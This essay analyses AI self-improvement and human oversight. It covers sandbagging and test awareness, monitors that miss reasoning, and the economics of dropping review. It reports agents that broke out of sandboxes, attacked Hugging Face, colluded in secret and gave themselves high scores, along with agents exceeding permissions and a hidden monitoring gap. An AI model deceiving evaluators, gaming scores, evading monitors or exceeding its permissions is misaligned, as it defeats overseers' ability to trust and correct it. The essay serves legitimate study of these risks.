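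Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, thinks people make too much of the ceiling. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he pointed out that the tasks were too easy only for a test that asks for 50% success, and argued that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He is right that 50% is a low bar for anyone who wants to rely on a model. But an evaluator looking for danger also needs to know what a model can do some of the time, particularly if it can easily try again. Marcus also says that METR's 80% curve has the same general shape as the 50% curve, so it would presumably reach a ceiling later too.

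METR has since added harder tasks and published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the older set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a horizon of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, and the full title of METR's update adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

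Longer tasks also cost more to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over $1 million. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, equally demanding tasks would have to be about ten times as long a year later. At the same hourly rate, timing people on them would cost over $10 million, and a single task would take one person eight working weeks. METR can estimate how long a task would take instead of timing anyone, but any error in the estimate carries over into the horizon.

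AI could in principle write the harder tests, but it isn't yet good at this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and found none of them useful, although its staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. OpenAI's coding agents succeeded in 29% of attempts to build environments for training and evaluating models, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If that gap lasts, AI will speed up some parts of development more than it speeds up test building.

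Even a test with enough hard tasks may measure the wrong thing. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By that measure, the 50% horizon on real work inside OpenAI would be only a few hours, about a tenth of the working week Faisal reports for METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice.

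METR's scoring method may be part of the explanation. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and less dependent on judgement. Few of the tasks limit resources or punish mistakes, and none involves working with other agents. But OpenAI's figures may hide some of the progress, because staff may hand over harder jobs as the agents improve. Naam's reading makes the prospect of runaway improvement less alarming, but it still leaves evaluators with two measures of ability that differ by a factor of about ten.

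### Models that recognise a test

Some Volkswagen diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly until the test was over. An AI model that recognises an evaluation could likewise behave better than usual, or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It doesn't need a long-term plan to do this, because training may have rewarded one kind of behaviour in situations that look like tests.

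Models have become better at recognising tests, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but they would have to keep doing so as the models improve. They can also search a reasoning model's written steps, by hand or with another AI system, for signs that it has noticed the test or is holding back.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions to make sure the results weren't misleading. METR expected to need considerable further work to extend the approach to more capable models.

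The main check on test awareness depends on reasoning that evaluators can read and that reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. When a monitor finds nothing suspicious in such reasoning, there may be nothing to find, or the monitor may have missed it. This weakens the check just as evaluators need it more.

### When reviewers cannot tell whether the work is sound

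When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the reviewers had time, scores and access to confidential material, but Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion. In the section on automated research and development, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field.

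METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because it was too small, its questions were too coarse, and its framing was a problem. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had miscounted one missing answer as a negative one. If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

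METR agreed with the conclusion anyway. By May it had other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. So Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk, though it hadn't shown that it was. The lack of reports was useful evidence only because Opus 4.6 had been in use for about three months. A company that builds a new model every six weeks wouldn't have that kind of evidence when deciding whether to use each one.

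A flawed survey is also relatively easy to criticise, since reviewers know what a good one looks like. They would have more trouble judging a new training method that an AI system devised for reasons they couldn't follow. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue that as models approach human ability in a field, human feedback may no longer be informative enough to improve them further. Their concern is training, but evaluation has a similar problem. A reviewer who can't tell a good answer from a slightly better one may also be unable to tell a good answer from one with a subtle flaw.

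### When checking is easier than producing

One reply is that reviewers can check work they couldn't do themselves. A proof may take years to find and an afternoon to read. If checking is much easier than producing, people could keep control of systems considerably more capable than they are.

Mathematics supports this reply best, because a computer can check proofs. Zvi, in *AI #196*, writes that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check that each step follows from the earlier ones. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 working hours a year, a person would need about 24 years to read the longer version. Nobody has to read it if the checking program works.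 People only need to understand the theorem's short statement and confirm that it is the one they meant.

Automatic tests can evaluate code fairly well, but they cover only what their writers thought of. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred recent studies, describes an experiment on a small coding agent. The project's ordinary tests rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed how the program behaved. Tests that researchers had selected to catch such changes rejected 59.9%, still missing about two in five. They also wrongly rejected 4.0% of revisions that left the program's behavior unchanged.

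Small improvements in how a model trains can be even harder to check. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers already compete. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

The number of training runs needed to tell a real improvement from random variation rises quickly as improvements get smaller. If training time has a standard deviation of 2% from run to run, and each version is run n times, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 2% × √(2/n). For a change that is supposed to save 1%, getting the error down to half the saving takes 32 runs of each version. For a change that saves 0.5%, it takes 128. A company can do this many runs with a model that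 trains in minutes, but not with one that takes months. For the larger model, the company has to test changes on small models and hope that the results carry over.

There is often no quick way to check a choice of research direction. If a company spends six months on one approach and makes progress, it still doesn't know whether another approach would have done better. People have to judge the choice in advance, using the same kind of expertise needed to make it. According to the Russian article, OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at telling which ideas deserve attention, although one of them doubted that this would last long.

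Long-term behaviour is hard to evaluate because serious failures may be rare or slow to appear. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company whose agents do a million tasks a day would still see about 100 failures a day. The 3/n estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful if it can tell the two apart. Evaluators also cannot learn from short trials, however many they run, how a system behaves after months of accumulating notes, tools and permissions.

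Ease of checking also affects where AI improves fastest. Epoch AI found its evidence of faster progress mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. This favours the optimists, because their reply works best for the tasks on which AI is advancing most quickly. But someone still has to decide whether a research direction makes sense and whether the resulting model is safe to use, and checking such decisions may be no easier than making them.

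### What researchers have tested so far

Experiments on self-improving systems have been short. Those that Pu and colleagues compare in most detail cover 15 rounds of an agent editing its own code, 20 or 40 rounds of an agent learning from experience, two cycles of training, and 100 steps of a search for better agents. These numbers aren't comparable, and none of the experiments shows whether an improvement lasts over many generations of models.

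Researchers have mainly tested whether systems get better at their tasks, and some do. The agent that edited its own code went from 17% to a peak of 53% on a set of 50 programming problems. But that experiment didn't include a version in which the part making the edits stayed fixed, so it can't show whether the agent also got better at improving itself. Two other experiments did include one, and Pu and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence that a revised method of improvement can work better than the original. More computing power can produce a similar effect, because a system that makes more attempts is more likely to find a good one. In one study that the survey cites, self-improving agents lost their advantage over simple search once both had similar resources.

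Researchers have done less to test whether systems keep to their safety rules as they improve, and whether people can still correct them. Pu and colleagues find few studies that measure capability, compliance with safety rules and human intervention in the same evolving system. There is also little evidence on whether a repair lasts once the system resumes changing itself.

In one experiment, researchers gave a self-improving coding system some tasks involving websites whose security certificates it couldn't verify. The part of the system that made improvements added a standing instruction to skip verification, which helped with those tasks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks too, even after the researchers had gone back to a clean set of tests.

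## The argument that slow oversight gives developers a reason to remove it

If evaluating a model takes longer than building its successor, a developer can wait for the evaluation or carry on without it. Pessimists argue that the faster AI improves, the more a developer gains by carrying on, and that competition will make it hard to wait.

Their argument is about review, the part of oversight in which people check AI work before the company relies on it. An engineer reading new code for the training software is doing review, and so is a team testing a finished model. The argument goes like this:

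1. Human review doesn't speed up as much as the AI work it checks.
2. Review therefore takes a growing share of each development cycle.
3. A developer gains from finishing each cycle sooner.
4. A rival may cut its own review first.
5. Nothing outside the company prevents it from cutting review.
6. So developers will thin out human review, then let it become nominal, and finally drop it.

Different sources state different parts of this argument. The first two premises appear in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It predicts that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will only review code, and that if they can't keep up, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, explains that development gets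 faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. The motive comes from Transformer, which argues that companies that automate first could gain a decisive advantage, so "there are major incentives to take humans out of the loop".

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, but her argument does not depend on developers being tempted to remove oversight. She argues that oversight will shrink if the companies' plans succeed. In her account, OpenAI and Anthropic already intend to have AI do most of their research, with people reading reports on the results, and there "simply isn't enough human attention available" to monitor so many AI agents.

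### What review costs a fast developer

Suppose a development cycle takes 100 days, 20 of them for review. AI then speeds up everything else s-fold, while review still takes 20 days. The cycle now takes 20 + 80/s days with review and 80/s days without it, so dropping review makes it

(20 + 80/s) / (80/s) = 1 + 0.25s

times faster.

| Speed-up of other work (s) | Days of other work | Days in cycle, with review | Review's share of cycle | Gain in speed from dropping review |
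| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 20% | 1.25x |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 33% | 1.5x |
| 10 | 8 | 28 | 71% | 3.5x |
| 100 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 96% | 26x |

Dropping review saves 20 days in every row, but a faster developer can do more in that time. At the original speed, 20 days cover a quarter of the other work in a cycle, compared with 25 whole unreviewed cycles at s = 100. The temptation to drop review therefore grows, even though the reviewers work as fast as before and their work is just as useful. A developer that keeps the 20-day review can never go more than five times as fast as it did originally, however fast its AI becomes.

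The 20% is invented, but it illustrates the possible scale. If Anthropic's cycle looked like this one and the company now moves 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, its cycle would take about 53 days, 33 of them for work other than review. Dropping review would then raise its speed from 1.9 to about 3.1 times the old pace, a bigger increase than all its gains since October 2025.

The most extreme numbers in the table depend on AI speeding up everything except review, but even the best researchers have to wait for large training runs. If 30 of the 80 days are spent waiting for computers, then at s = 100 the cycle takes 50.5 days with review and 30.5 without, so dropping review makes it about 1.7 times faster rather than 26 times. Review's share of the cycle levels off at 40%, so premise 2 is true only up to a point. People can also do some of the review while a training run finishes,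 which adds no time to the cycle.

The incentive to remove oversight is therefore strongest for work that involves little waiting, such as writing software and running small experiments. It is much weaker for large training runs, though a company that fears a rival may still care a great deal about going 1.7 times as fast.

### What happened to review at one software company

The best evidence on the first two premises comes from ordinary software development. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague would normally review before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802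 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of this reflects a general upward trend at the company, and the researchers' main estimate of the effect of AI is a more cautious 1.46 times. They also found that the typical pull request got bigger, so the increase wasn't just the same work split into smaller pieces.

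The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. Reviewing changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The percentages alone don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 at the end. By a rough calculation, the number on which a person commented rose from 39 to 65, so people at the company did more reviewing than before. But by the same calculation, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

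This fits the first stage of the predicted decline, in which review becomes less thorough. Some of the oversight may also be nominal. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Those silent approvals don't prove that nobody was checking, though, because a reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong.

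The company's code didn't get noticeably worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and give little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain. The result is reassuring about ordinary software, but it also shows how review could keep shrinking. A company that cuts review and sees no harm has a reason to cut more, even though the failures that pessimists worry about most may be too rare to show up in a year of data.

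Reviewing a change also seems to take longer when AI wrote it. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval, after allowing for their size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, show a similar pattern. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests that AI agents made to popular projects, though some maintainers may have read them without recording it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that people who worked with AI had most of their changes accepted without explicit review, and that contributors who didn't own the code got approval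 faster than core members did. Many open-source projects aren't in a commercial race, so the volume of changes alone may be enough to reduce review. This supports premise 1 but suggests that competition isn't always the cause.

### Review inside the AI companies

There is less direct evidence about the companies that build the most capable models, and most of it comes from statements by their staff. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects several examples. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people are becoming less able, and less willing, to take "true ownership" of research that AI models drive. He barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who writes under the name roon, said that staff have to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced, although "even 1-1.5 generations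 ago people were reading the code".

Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who created its coding tool Claude Code, has described adopting AI as a series of steps. At step 3, people mostly intervene only when something goes wrong. At step 4, AI agents start most of the other agents, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny put Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check that people understand the work. Anthropic's definition of work that Claude leads also doesn't require the people who approve the work to understand it.

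These remarks come from only a few people and don't show that an AI company has stopped reviewing its most important decisions, but they do suggest that the amount of AI output is already a problem. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume may overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything too difficult for experts to understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code was growing while human review comments per line were falling.

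People may get worse at reviewing if they rely on AI to do the work. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers learning a new programming library with AI became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average weren't much faster. If the same happens to experienced researchers, human review could slow down while AI speeds up. The experiments covered learning only one library, so this is just a possibility.

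### Why a company might not wait for its rivals

Premise 3, that developers gain from speed, is the easiest to accept. Piper notes that the share of OpenAI's research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. The company is unlikely to have done this if it expected little in return. Investors also have a lot at stake in fast progress. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, and reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares in November. Salvaggio is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, but a company can benefit from investors' belief in rapid self-improvement whether or not it happens.

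The rivalry in premise 4 makes waiting riskier. Suppose two companies are both in the table's third row, where the AI works ten times as fast on everything except review. Over 56 days, a company that keeps its review completes two cycles, and a rival that drops it completes seven. If both drop it, neither gets a lead, and both rely on models that people haven't checked. Each might prefer that both keep reviewing but still be afraid of being the only one that does.

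Developers' leads over their rivals are often small. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on one test of AI agents, at a twentieth of the cost. A company could easily lose a lead of that size by waiting a few weeks.

Anthropic's February 2026 change to its safety policy is the clearest sign that rivals affect what a company will promise. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over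 a competitor.

This is good evidence for premise 4, because a company that had presented itself as careful made its willingness to stop depend on how far ahead it was. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion, because Anthropic changed a promise about pausing, not its rules for human review, and it did hold back some of its work later that year. Anthropic may also have had a respectable reason for the change, since a pause by a careful company could leave everyone worse off if a careless one takes the lead. According to Scientific American, Anthropic told the public in June that it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", which a company can sincerely want while refusing to slow down alone.

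Premise 5 is about whether anyone outside the company could stop it from cutting review. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* observes that most existing frameworks assume that a person can observe an AI system, evaluate it and step in. The best-known American example, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model to the public don't cover a model that it uses internally to build the next one. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published scheme that requires developers to prove that their staff understand the work before it continues.

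An optimist can accept this. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball supports laws and norms that would keep people in practical control of AI development everywhere. If governments passed and enforced such laws, premise 5 would become false, and premise 4 would be much weaker because rivals would also have to keep reviewing.

### Delays that developers accepted in 2026

If competition made every delay unbearable, developers would never stop work voluntarily. In 2026 they did so several times.

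In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) meant to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

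OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions.

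These decisions show that developers can accept weeks of delay even in a close race. But OpenAI paused training after its systems had already escaped environments meant to contain them. The incentive argument is mainly about routine review, which takes time in every cycle, including the many in which nothing seems wrong. A developer that pauses after an incident might still skip routine review.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the optimists, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem and the company held back a product as a result. This wouldn't have happened if the company had already made its review nominal. But withholding a model from the public doesn't by itself stop a company from using it in research, where the argument applies most directly.

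The delays also overlapped. When OpenAI paused training in August, Anthropic was holding back some of its own work, so neither company could take full advantage of the other's delay. That fits premise 4, because a company has less to fear from a delay that its rivals share.

Since October, the pace has picked up again. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, no more than about two months after the planned date for the shelved model. InfoCity reports that Astra is the first public model OpenAI has rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, and that the company responded by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests. So OpenAI added safeguards as it sped up, but they are largely automatic, and we can't tell from them how much its researchers understand.

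Calls for a longer pause have also grown. Mowshowitz writes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged developers to pause or slow down after METR's study of Anthropic. Developers lose more progress by waiting as AI speeds up their work. If a company moves at twice its old pace, an 11-day pause sets it back by what used to be 22 days of progress.

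### When mistakes cost more than review

One objection is that a developer gains nothing by finishing sooner if the result is broken. Careful manufacturers keep their quality inspectors because recalls are expensive, and a developer might keep human review for the same reason. If the objection holds, premise 3 is false, or at least true in fewer cases.

A simple comparison shows when review pays for itself. Let p be the chance that review prevents a serious mistake in a given cycle, and let L be the number of days the mistake would cost the developer. Twenty days of review are worth it if

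p × L > 20.

For review to save time overall, such a mistake must cause a delay of more than 40 days if review prevents it in half of all cycles, or more than 400 days if review prevents it in one cycle out of twenty.

L also depends on the AI's speed. Suppose a mistake at worst forces the company to repeat one cycle of work. That takes eight days at s = 10 and less than a day at s = 100, so 20 days of review would never be worth the time. But a faster AI doesn't much reduce the loss from a stolen model or a serious injury to someone outside the company. A self-interested developer would therefore stop reviewing work that is easy to redo and keep reviewing decisions that could lead to a disaster.

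That would be a fairly good outcome if developers could tell the two apart, but often they can't. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in AI research can end up in trained models, where they may go unnoticed and are expensive to fix because the company has to retrain the model. A developer that never notices a mistake will count its cost as zero. It could test what its review catches by planting mistakes, or by telling an AI system to sabotage an experiment, and seeing whether anyone notices. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal of the second kind.

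The comparison also includes only the developer's own losses. If an unchecked model would mostly harm other people, the developer may rationally skip a review that would be well worth doing for society as a whole.

### Penalties from customers, insurers and courts

Penalties could make the developer pay for harm to others. Customers could leave after a failure, insurers could charge more to cover a company that doesn't review, and courts could award damages. Such penalties would count against premise 5, that nothing outside the company prevents it from cutting review. OpenAI already has reason to worry about claims because, according to The Straits Times, it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

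The National Law Review suggests that AI regulation could borrow from finance, where firms have long had to name a supervisor for each automated system they deploy. Some evidence suggests that such responsibility changes behaviour. Mosier and colleagues (1996), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, found in experiments that people who felt accountable for a decision did more to check an automated system's output.

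But a penalty can discourage a developer only if someone discovers the failure and traces it back to the developer. OpenAI didn't detect the attack on Hugging Face until one of the targets had begun tracking it. Customers are even less likely to see how a company reviews its internal research. They see the finished product, which may work well for years before a hidden flaw matters. Insurers have a similar problem because they need a record of past losses to set a price, and the failures that pessimists fear have hardly any record.

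A developer worth $1.4 trillion also can't compensate people for $10 trillion in harm, so even if courts worked perfectly, it would still treat the largest disasters as less costly than they are. Penalties therefore work best against failures that are moderately serious and fairly common. They probably give developers a good reason to keep reviewing code that handles customers' data, but less reason to look for a rare flaw in how a model will behave several generations later.

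### When AI speeds up review

Review might also get faster, which would make premise 1 false. If AI makes review r times as fast, the gain from dropping it is 1 + 0.25s/r instead of 1 + 0.25s. At s = 10, making review five times as fast reduces the gain from 3.5x to 1.5x. If review speeds up as much as everything else, the gain stays at 1.25x.

AI already helps with some review at Anthropic, where an automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat site. Those bugs had all got past the company's checks at the time, so the test shows that AI can add a good deal to human review, but not that AI can replace it, because the test left out bugs that people caught and AI might have missed.

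OpenAI used AI to check its defences during the September pause. Teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, found previously unknown flaws, and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. People alone might well have needed more than 11 days for this. OpenAI also said it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their actions from its monitors.

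The AI checks may not be enough, though. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a trial review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

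The harder question is whether review is still human once AI does most of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over review that people were no longer doing, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. A pessimist can fairly say that this is the predicted outcome, described more favorably. Piper worries that people will depend on AI to tell them what other AI systems are doing. Ball replies that every leading company's safety strategy already relies on AI for tasks such as monitoring agents, and that safety would be much harder without it.

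Whether AI helps or replaces human review depends on what people do with the time it saves. When an AI reviewer filters out routine bugs, an engineer may understand more than before if she uses the time to study one difficult change properly, but she understands less about each change if she approves ten times as many.

People can also save time by reviewing only a sample of the research. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in a thesis defence. If they can't, work that depends on that research stops until they can. The time spent on audits doesn't have to rise with the amount of AI output, and the threat of an audit gives people a reason to keep up with their own work. Auditors who could stop development would also be the kind of outside check that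 is missing, according to premise 5.

Sampling works well for finding widespread problems, such as a team that no longer understands most of what it approves, but it is unlikely to catch a single dangerous change. If one change in 10,000 is dangerous and auditors check 100 at random, they have a 1% chance of seeing it.

### Whether anyone has to act in bad faith

Developers can end up removing oversight without anyone acting in bad faith. An engineer with 40 changes to review in a morning can sensibly spend her time on those that look risky. Her manager sees that the code works and gives her more to review. The company's leaders see a rival catching up and, having no record of serious failures, decide that an AI reviewer is good enough for most purposes. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can turn into "rubber stamps"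 simply because they can't check AI agents' work in time.

Company leaders may even agree with the pessimists about where this leads. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Being Against Handoverism* (December 2026) that most AI companies and their leaders know that handing control to AI is deeply unwanted, but have no better solution. If he is right, asking whether these leaders are sincere does little good.

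A company acting in bad faith could have people keep signing off on changes without reading them, so that it still looked careful. Honest companies might not notice that their own review was getting worse. The business-software company hit its target for merged pull requests while people were reading less of the code, which the target didn't measure. According to He and colleagues, companies should set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. Cao proposes measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is.

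## Why pessimists think control would not survive without human evaluation

A company that stops checking its AI's work has not yet lost control of it, because it could bring the reviewers back next month. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who hand decisions to AI may still be able to overrule it, replace it or change the arrangement. To get from missing evaluation to lost control, pessimists need four more premises:

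1. AI systems may have aims that their developers did not intend.
2. A system that no one has properly evaluated can pass such aims on to its successors.
3. More capable successors are harder to correct.
4. At some point correction fails for good.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Cases of AI agents cheating on a test, for example, support the first premise but have very little bearing on the fourth.

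### Where unintended aims come from

In this argument, a system's aim is whatever result its behaviour reliably works towards. A chess program aims at checkmate in this sense, whether or not it wants anything.

A modern AI system develops its aims during training, rather than having developers write them into its code. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward is for passing a test, faking a pass may earn it too. Even when the reward is right, the system may learn something that only coincided with it during training. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) describes a system that researchers trained to open locked chests in a virtual world, using one key for each chest. The training world always had more chests than keys, so every key the system collected let it open another chest. When the researchers moved the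 system to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

An AI system that aims to get reward could come into conflict with people. Michael Cohen argues in *The loss of control of AI* (2026) that an agent trained to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward, so that people can no longer interfere, if it can confidently do so. Cohen lists several possible solutions, including training agents to imitate people, to be pessimistic, or to be "myopic" (to care only about the near future). All of them seem to make the system less capable, so a developer racing against competitors has a reason not to use them.

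In Cohen's argument, an agent that can't yet take control of its reward has no reason to try, so it may behave well, including in evaluations, for as long as people can stop it. But the argument doesn't show that every capable system will seek power. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this depends on what the system learned and the limits it works under.

### The Hugging Face breach and other incidents

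The best public evidence for the first premise is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, described the breach in a series of lectures in Toronto in November. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) summarises his account. The agents, working in an isolated environment, found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks and worked out that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. They got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they had effectively taken over parts of OpenAI's internal system and were giving themselves high scores.

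METR investigated the incident and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The breach is strong evidence that the agents had an aim OpenAI didn't intend. OpenAI wanted to measure their abilities, but the agents pursued a high score even when that meant deceiving the people measuring them. It is much weaker evidence that they had any aim that outlasts a test. An agent that only wants a high score and an agent that wants power would both have a reason to take over the grading, so we can't tell from the breach which kind these were.

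In Christiano's view, the breach "followed almost the same arc an AI takeover attempt would", according to the summary of the lectures in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Both are big differences, and a sceptic could say they separate cheating from rebellion. Christiano described the harm so far as "very small-scale", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, but he worries that the same failure in a much more capable system might extend beyond the grading.

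People also disagree about how much to blame the AI and how much to blame those who instructed it and chose its environment. OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking skills, so their hacking something is less surprising than it would be from agents doing accounts. But the purpose of the test doesn't explain why they gave themselves marks.

Other incidents reveal less about aims. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests were misconfigured, so the models may have been following instructions without recognising that the targets were real. OpenAI's research model that got onto the internet in September, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its permissions, might also have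 crossed their limits without any hidden purpose. Together these cases make it hard to dismiss the July breach as a freak event, but they don't show that the systems shared an aim or that any of them passed one on.

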